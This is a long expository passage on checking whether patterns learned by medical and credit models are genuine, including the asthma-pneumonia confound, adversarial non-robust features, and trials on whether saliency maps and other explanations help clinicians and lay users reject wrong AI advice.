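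The scans are promising, but Obermeyer calls the link preliminary, and no biopsies have confirmed it. Confirming the prediction would require showing that scarring is more common in patients with the slurring than in similar patients without it. The American and Taiwanese results support the network's overall score, which also draws on familiar features, so they are weaker evidence for the slurring itself.

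### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

A pattern can be true and recur everywhere but still be dangerous to use. In the 1990s, an American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One of its methods produced readable rules, including one that patients with asthma were *less* likely to die. Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where effective treatment made them less likely to die than other patients.

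Suppose 11% of all pneumonia patients die, but only 5% of those with asthma do, because they get intensive care. Without it, 20% of them would die at home. (Apart from the 11%, these figures are invented.) A model that gives asthmatic patients a 5% risk matches the records. But if a hospital sends them home because of this score, they lose the care that kept their risk low, and four times as many die. Data from another hospital would not reveal the problem if that hospital also treated asthmatic patients aggressively. Recognizing it requires knowing why the pattern exists and how people will use the prediction.

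The project's neural networks were its most accurate models. On one dataset their AUROC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which is a weighted sum like the pneumothorax miniature. The project's researchers still rejected the networks because, although the asthma problem could have been corrected, nobody could tell what else the networks had learned. For instance, if extra care had also given pregnant women a low death rate, the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk.

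In 2015, Caruana and colleagues reanalyzed the records of 14,199 of these patients using a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature, plus terms for a few pairs. Its AUROC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest. A doctor could compare each curve with medical knowledge. Risk rose with the level of urea nitrogen in the blood, as expected, because high levels can indicate kidney damage or heart failure. But patients with no recorded measurement also had a low risk, probably because doctors don't order the test for people who seem well.

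The asthma pattern appeared again, along with a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later summary of the work, adds heart disease to the list. It suggests that the old networks had learned these patterns too, and that nobody noticed because the rule-based method had produced no rules about them. Checking only the patterns already suspected is therefore not enough.

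Experts can repair such a model by setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. They can't check the new value against the archive, since it contains few asthmatic patients who went without intensive care. The edit may also lower the measured accuracy. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, adds that the unedited model suits health insurers. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care, and the prediction doesn't change that care.

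### A rule from lending

Lenders similarly expect a borrower with more debt relative to income to be more likely to default. To check a credit model against this expectation, a tester can raise an applicant's debt, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the predicted risk ever falls.

Developers can also build the rule into the model as a monotonicity constraint, which prevents the predicted risk from falling as debt rises. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025) examines how much such constraints reduce accuracy on five public credit datasets, using three programs for boosted decision trees. A constrained model would follow the rule whether or not the data supported it, so its agreement with lending knowledge has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no longer evidence.

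The study also imposed constraints in the wrong direction, which can test the data. If forcing the risk to fall as debt rises makes the model much less accurate, the data contain the pattern lenders expect. If accuracy barely changes, the model probably gets little from that feature.

*Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026) used five datasets to test a related rule that a larger balance or longer arrears must never lower the risk score. Networks that learned from borrowers' histories under this rule improved accuracy when the rest of the scoring system was tightly constrained. When the rest of the system could use many unconstrained features, the gain was statistically indistinguishable from zero. For mortgages, the researchers trained the networks on loans from a boom and tested them on loans from a crisis. Default rates differed sevenfold between the two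 periods, and the researchers concluded that the networks also needed information about the wider economy. A model can follow the rule in both periods and still produce badly wrong estimates of the level of risk.

*Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) points out that a model can satisfy the rule and still have different error rates, or poor calibration, for some groups of borrowers.

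### Predictive patterns that nobody recognises

Experts can compare a pattern the classifier has learned with what they know only if they can perceive the pattern. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many of the patterns classifiers use are imperceptible to humans. They call a pattern a non-robust feature if it predicts the class well but tiny changes to the input can make it indicate a different class. On their account, an adversarial example changes the classifier's decision because it contains non-robust features of another class.

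Their main experiment works roughly like this:

1. Take a photograph of a dog and change it slightly, so that a trained network classifies it as a cat.
2. Label the altered photograph "cat", although it still looks like a dog to any person.
3. Build a whole training set this way and train a new network on it.
4. Test the new network on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

The new network does well on the ordinary photographs. In the version where the new labels are random, it can't have learned anything useful from the visible content of the training images, so it must have learned from the tiny changes. These changes therefore contain patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats. This weakens the argument that the model has learned nothing real because an invisible change flipped its decision.

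Later work disputes how far the argument goes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes a stricter standard: if features are as useful as natural ones, a network should also be able to learn good general representations from them alone. It concludes that adversarial examples do not meet this standard.

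*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) draws the distinction most relevant to a hospital, between two kinds of non-robust features. Some are small patterns linked to visible ones, as the fine texture of fur is to the shape of a cat. Others are artefacts of the dataset, independent of anything a person would recognise. Both kinds predict the label on test images from the same collection, so the experiment with the relabelled dogs doesn't separate them. On X-rays, a faint trace of one hospital's scanner would be a non-robust feature, but "real" only in the sense that it predicts the label in that archive.

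### Should an uncorroborated pattern be rejected?

One view is that a pattern should be understood before anyone relies on it, at least where mistakes are serious. If nobody knows what produces a pattern, nobody can tell when it will stop working. Also, most unfamiliar patterns may be artefacts. Suppose 10 of every 100 are genuine, and a test at a second hospital passes 90% of the genuine ones and 30% of the artefacts. Then 9 genuine patterns and 27 artefacts pass, so a pattern that passes is only 25% likely to be genuine. The asthma case shows that even a genuine pattern can mislead when nobody understands its cause.

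The opposite answer is that a field's knowledge is incomplete, and a rule that admits only familiar patterns would prevent anyone from benefiting from new ones. More than 86% of the patients the ECG network flagged had not been flagged by the standard ultrasound measure. Doctors also accept treatments because trials show they work, sometimes long before anyone knows how. They prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before researchers worked out how it relieves pain.

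The second answer is right that a trial could justify using a pattern, but a trial is itself a demanding form of corroboration. It tests what happens when people act on the prediction, so it would have exposed the asthma problem. The argument therefore supports testing unfamiliar patterns, but not relying on them untested.

How much evidence is enough depends on the action. Suppose acting on a pattern gains *g* if it is genuine and loses *l* if it is an artefact. Acting is worthwhile on average if the probability that the pattern is genuine exceeds

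*l*/(*g* + *l*)

The threshold is 0.90 if the loss would be nine times the gain, as it might be for implanting a device, and 0.20 if the loss would be a quarter of the gain, as it might be for an extra scan. Obermeyer takes a similar view of the ECG finding in Scientific American, where he advises against implanting a defibrillator based on the score and suggests using it to decide who gets further tests. Sumeet Chugh, a cardiac arrest specialist who was not involved, says much more research is needed before such findings help select patients for the device.

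### Keeping expectations out of the comparison

Confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence as support for what one already believes, enters easily here because experts can find a biological reason for almost any highlighted area. *Multidimensional deep learning for grading and prognostic assessment of intrahepatic mass-forming cholangiocarcinoma*, a study of a bile duct cancer, interprets its Grad-CAM maps this way. Where the highlighted areas were bright on one kind of MRI scan, the researchers attributed the brightness to densely packed tumour cells. On another kind, they attributed it to dead tissue and mucus. They concluded that the model had picked up biologically meaningful patterns. But these explanations for bright areas of a tumour hold whatever the model does, so a poor model whose map landed on the tumour could have received the same interpretation.

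Researchers can also interpret a negative result as support for a model. *A Foundation Model Based CT Biomarker for Non‐Invasive Prediction of Response* compared a model's risk groups with the number of mutations in the tumours of 110 lung cancer patients, and found no significant association. The researchers cautiously suggest that the model may be capturing other biological information. An association would probably have counted in the model's favour too. By Bayes' rule, the two outcomes can't both raise the probability that a pattern is genuine. If a map that highlights the lung raises it from 0.50 to 0.60, a map that highlights somewhere else has to lower it.

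Blinding prevents experts from favouring the classifier's answer. In the skin-cancer audit, the dermatologists did not know which image the classifier had called malignant.

Written predictions prevent people from changing the standard after they see the result. A radiologist could record in advance that erasing the lung's edge will lower the logit by at least 1, that erasing the drain will lower it by less than 0.2, and that any other result counts against the model. The protein study similarly turned each description into a claim that the catalogue could contradict.

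Decoys test whether the experts would approve any explanation they were shown. All 17 features in the protein study had first passed an intruder test, in which a judge has to pick out the one example that does not activate a feature from several that do. For saliency maps, a hospital could train a second model to rely on drains and mix that model's maps, as decoys, with maps from its own model. If radiologists approve 14 of 20 decoys, the probability of approval under "artefact" is about 0.7. The likelihood ratio is then at most 1/0.7, or about 1.4, which is the value if they would approve every map from a genuine model. Their approval could therefore raise a probability of 0.5 to no more than 0.59.

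*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) tests the features that sparse autoencoders find against statistical decoys called knockoffs. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature that is related to the other features in the same way but adds no information about the label. Suppose 40 features predict the label better than their copies by at least some margin, while 3 copies predict it better than their originals by at least the same margin. The usual estimate of the share of false discoveries among the 40 is (3 + 1)/40, or 10%, with the 1 added as a safety correction. This method guards against patterns that arise by chance, but not against artefacts. A drain feature would still outperform its copy, because drains do predict the label in the archive.

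## Whether explanations help people catch wrong decisions

Explanations have two different uses. Before a hospital adopts a pneumothorax detector, explanations can help staff learn which patterns the model relies on. Once the detector is in use, a radiologist may use a saliency map to decide whether to believe the detector's answer for a particular patient.

An explanation that helps people decide whether to approve a classifier may not help them catch its individual errors. Suppose a pneumothorax detector relies on the lung's edge, as it should, but mistakes a fold of skin for the edge of a collapsed lung. A map that faithfully shows what the detector relied on would highlight the fold, a thin line at the side of the chest, just as it would highlight a real edge, so the radiologist can recognise the mistake only from the film itself.

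An explanation can help people catch errors only if it looks different when the model is wrong, and if users notice the difference and act on it. Researchers have tested both conditions.

### Saliency maps at a new hospital

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether saliency maps look different when a classifier is wrong. They used chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States to train a convolutional network, DenseNet-121, and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches. They then tested both networks on new X-rays from the same hospital, from Stanford Hospital and from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions, checking each X-ray for up to 12 findings, such as an enlarged heart. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks reported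 were wrong, depending on the network and the site, so a reliable warning would have been valuable.

Chapagai and colleagues measured each map's concentration by dividing the share of the attribution on the chest by the share of the image the chest covered. If the chest covers half the image and receives 80% of the attribution, the concentration is 1.6. An evenly spread map scores 1. The convolutional network's Grad-CAM maps had a median concentration of about 1.6 at every site, for both correct and incorrect findings.

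The maps were also poor at locating disease. Across 520 findings at Stanford, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the area radiologists had outlined 57.5% of the time for the convolutional network and 38.1% of the time for the transformer. Other radiologists, asked to mark one point, placed it inside the area 88.8% of the time.

The main test was whether concentration could rank right findings above wrong ones, measured by AUROC. These are the results for the convolutional network:

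| Site | Reported findings that were wrong | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the map's concentration | Change from adding concentration to confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 64% | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 47% | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 57% | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |

For the last column, the researchers fitted an error detector on NIH films using the margin and how much the score changed when they mirrored the film, then added the map's concentration as an input. The results rule out an improvement of more than 0.011 from this addition for both networks at all three sites.

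In Hanoi, adding the map made the convolutional network's error detector worse because the relation between map concentration and error had reversed. At the NIH, among findings with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, so the detector treated concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, findings with more concentrated maps were more often right. The relation shifted in the same direction for LIME and SHAP maps. Refitting the detector on Hanoi films corrected the sign but still brought no clear improvement for reported findings. Refitting did help detect some missed findings, by up to 0.052 at Stanford.

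Chapagai and colleagues think much of the reversal came from the mix of findings. For example, maps for an enlarged heart might always be concentrated and maps for thickened pleura always spread out. If 30% of the heart findings and 50% of the pleura findings were right at one hospital, and 70% and 40% at another, a concentrated map would suggest an error at the first hospital and a correct answer at the second. Yet among heart findings alone, or pleura findings alone, the map would not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

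A map can easily look plausible when the finding is wrong, because whatever misled the network is usually in the chest too. In the convolutional network, before Grad-CAM removes the negative cells, the cells of the map add up to a fixed multiple of the logit minus a constant. The map therefore only distributes the score over the film, so only the location could add information. Both networks passed the weight randomization test, so their maps did depend on what they had learned.

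Confidence was a modestly useful warning of wrong findings, and a better one than how concentrated the maps were. Of the convolutional network's Hanoi findings, 57% were wrong. Keeping only the half with the largest margins lowered that share to 42%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps lowered it to 50%.

But thresholds chosen at the NIH often failed elsewhere. At Stanford, the convolutional network detected only 0.8% of cases of fluid in the lungs, compared with 42.4% at the NIH. It still ranked the films well, with an AUROC of 0.83. A hospital therefore has to reset the thresholds on its own cases before using the margin as a warning.

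This is strong evidence against using the share of attribution on the chest to flag wrong decisions automatically. It is weaker evidence about what a radiologist might notice, because the measure counts a map that highlights only the wrong part of the lung as fully plausible, and the study had no human readers.

### Clinicians and a biased model

In a randomized study published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues showed 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants the records and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes. Without help, they were right 73.0% of the time.

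Each clinician then saw three cases with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Heatmaps recovered only 2.3 percentage points of the accuracy that clinicians lost when they used the biased model (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heatmaps may therefore have helped modestly, but even a gain of 7.2 points would leave clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

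The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that one biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. This should have made the fault easy to spot, unlike in Chapagai and colleagues' study, where the maps for right and wrong findings looked much alike, but many clinicians still followed the model.

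### Counting right and wrong advice separately

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice. Overall accuracy mixes the two. For a yes-or-no decision,

accuracy = *a*·*p* + (1 − *a*)·(1 − *w*)

where *a* is the share of advice that is right, *p* is the share of right advice that the person follows, and *w* is the share of wrong advice that the person follows. If 75% of the advice is right, someone who follows all of it is right 75% of the time and catches no errors. An explanation can therefore raise accuracy just by making people more compliant.

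This happened in an experiment on used-car prices by Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people without professional experience in the car trade whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable. An AI system that was right about 75% of the cars gave advice based on photographs and technical specifications. Some participants also saw a written explanation, the separate assessments from the photographs and the specifications, or both:

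| Shown with the advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% | 56% | 62% |
| Separate assessments | 72% | 64% | 63% |
| Explanation | 72% | 60% | 64% |
| Both | 77% | 65% | 67% |

Accuracy rose by five points from the top row to the bottom. But participants followed right advice more often than wrong advice by about 12 points in the top row and 13 in the bottom, so they had hardly become better at telling right advice from wrong. They would have been even more accurate if they had followed all the advice.

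More scepticism would not have helped the participants either. They rejected the advice in 30.5% of their decisions, and the advice was right in about two-thirds of those cases. The value of a human check depends on the person knowing something that the model doesn't, which is more likely for a radiologist than for an amateur judging car prices.

A trial should also record what people would have decided alone. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that when someone's first decision already matches the AI's advice, their final decision doesn't show whether they relied on it. The useful cases are those where the two differ, because we can then see whether the person switches to the advice.

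*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that when doctors saw a wrong AI suggestion, their diagnosis matched it in 56.9% of cases. When the suggestion was hidden, their diagnosis still matched it in 40.4% of cases, because doctors and AI tend to find the same cases hard. Only the difference of 16.5 percentage points can be due to the advice, and with about 50 cases in each group, it was not statistically significant.

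Many trials are too small to show whether explanations help people reject wrong advice. A trial needs about 390 decisions on wrong advice in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the rejection rate from 40% to 50%, if the decisions are independent. That means about 1,550 decisions per group in total if the AI is right 75% of the time, and nearly 7,800 if it is right 95% of the time. Researchers can add wrong advice, as Jabbour and colleagues did, but participants who see frequent errors may become warier than they would be at work.

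### Trials in which explanations helped

Some recent trials do report a benefit. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked alone, while others had advice from the language model GPT-4 in one of three formats:

| Format | Accuracy of the advice itself | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation |
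|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short reasons | 65% (first diagnosis) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 80.0% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

Radiologists clearly made the best decisions when shown step-by-step reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that this reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors, but the last column gives little support for this. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as without it, though the cases with wrong diagnoses were not exactly the same in each format.

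Part of the gain probably came from better advice. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained when the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was correct. It was not significant when they kept only cases where the formats were all correct or all incorrect, but that comparison leaves out many informative cases. Step-by-step text from a language model also differs from a saliency map, and it may not describe how the model reached its answer.

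Explanations in a specialist's own terms may work better than heatmaps. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) tested a classifier that names the recognised signs of melanoma it has found and marks where they are. With melanomas and harmless moles weighted equally, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with the AI's diagnosis alone and 82.7% with explanations as well. Thirty-four dermatologists improved and 20 got worse. However, all 76 saw the images with the diagnosis alone first and with explanations later, so some of the improvement could come from seeing the images a second time.

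The most promising result for detecting errors comes from a study of lending decisions. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people, most with little experience of lending, to decide on eight loan applications. Some had no help, some saw a prediction with the model's confidence and overall accuracy, and the rest also saw feature attributions, similar past cases, rules or counterfactuals. No explanation significantly improved participants' accuracy under the study's strict test. But in a later analysis, counterfactuals widened the gap between how often participants agreed with correct predictions and how often they agreed with wrong ones.

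A counterfactual might help people catch wrong decisions because it gives them something to judge. If a model would have approved an applicant who was two years older, a loan officer can see that two years should not matter. However, Cau and Spano found this effect after trying several analyses, with only about 48 people per condition. Participants also found counterfactuals harder to understand than feature attributions. A new trial designed to test the effect would be worthwhile.

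Reviews of the medical trials also find mixed results. In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, explanations improved performance in five of 13 studies, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a study that gave clinicians correct or incorrect advice and found that explanations made them better overall at accepting the correct advice and rejecting the incorrect advice. Explanations therefore sometimes help, but a hospital cannot assume that a particular explanation will help its own staff.

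### Why an explanation can make wrong advice more convincing

Advice can mislead experts even without an explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The most experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

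An explanation may make advice more persuasive without giving the user any way to check it. Mishra and colleagues suggest that this happened in their experiment, because the explanations described how the system had reached its answer but added no new evidence about the car. If a bank's model attributes a refusal to high debt, a loan officer can check the debt against a bank statement but cannot tell from the application whether debt deserved an attribution of 0.3 or 0.1.

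Many explanations also show only the evidence for the classifier's decision. When a classifier wrongly detects a pneumothorax, a Grad-CAM map highlights whatever looked like one and omits any normal lung markings that should have ruled it out. A radiologist who starts from the map may look for reasons to agree with the classifier.

Seeing assessments agree can also persuade people to follow wrong advice. In the car experiment, the system was right 75% of the time whether or not its assessments of the photographs and the specifications agreed. When the two assessments agreed, showing them to participants raised the rate at which they followed wrong advice from 62.5% to 75.0%. When the assessments disagreed, showing them made almost no difference, so participants did not treat disagreement as a warning.

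Explanations can also draw people's attention away from the case they are judging. Mishra and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who could see how a model worked were less likely to notice its large errors. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the AI's explanations more tended to report relying on the system more, while those who used the underlying evidence tended to report relying on it less. These correlations were small, and causation could run the other way, because people who already trust a system may not bother with the evidence.

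### What to show the user

The simplest thing a hospital or bank can show its staff besides an explanation is the model's confidence score. In Cau and Spano's experiment, the odds that participants would follow a prediction were about 3.4 times as high when the model's confidence was high. This helps only to the extent that confident predictions are more likely to be correct, because participants tended to reject correct predictions with low confidence and accept wrong ones with high confidence.

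*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the theory of conformal prediction does not determine how a person should best use a prediction set, even though a set seems more cautious because it can contain several answers. For example, a doctor who gets {pneumonia, heart failure} with 90% coverage does not know which is more likely, or how much weight to give their own judgement that it is something else.

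Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested a related idea with 228 critical care physicians. They chose complex cases in which the AI's advice was often poor, and a panel of experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand. Physicians saw one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or up to three options to avoid:

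| Advice | Best treatment chosen | If physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommendation | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians given a single recommendation did significantly better than those given options to avoid, although the researchers had expected less prescriptive advice to protect physicians from the AI's mistakes. When the single recommendation was poor, physicians often chose a neighbouring treatment, such as a slightly different amount of fluid, and these treatments were usually much better than more distant ones. Some physicians wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient, while others found conflicting options frustrating.

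None of the advice formats differed significantly from no advice, so the trial doesn't show that a single recommendation improves care. The options had no coverage guarantee, so the results are only a rough guide to how doctors would use conformal sets.

The evidence for each kind of display is uneven:

| Display | What the trials support |
|---|---|
| Score | People follow confident predictions more, including wrong ones, so it needs calibration on local cases |
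| Prediction set or list of options | No clear benefit, and long lists can confuse |
| Saliency map or feature attribution | Little or no gain over the prediction alone, and no reliable protection against wrong advice |
| Named clinical signs | A small gain in one study that was not randomized |
| Similar past cases | Mixed results |
| Counterfactual | A possible gain in rejecting wrong advice, not yet confirmed |
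| Warning of an unusual input | Not tested in these trials |

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates one experiment in the attribution row among the most reliable of the 51 studies it reviews. In that experiment, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map. The gain from adding the saliency map was not significant. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the format of an explanation changed how much 22 doctors trusted the system and how long they took, but not their accuracy, which was above 95% throughout and so left little room for improvement.

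Chu and colleagues cite studies in which seeing similar past cases made doctors more accurate, but Cau and Spano found that similar cases had no measurable effect in lending. They also cite an earlier stock-trading experiment in which people were more likely to follow a confident but wrong AI when shown similar cases than when shown other kinds of explanation.

Warnings of unusual inputs are worth testing because they could catch cases where a classifier's confidence is unreliable, such as a salary entered in cents or a film from an unfamiliar machine. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends that a system give no answer for inputs it does not support. It also recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision. From these records, a hospital could compare how often its radiologists correct the detector's mistakes with how often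 they abandon a correct reading because of its result.
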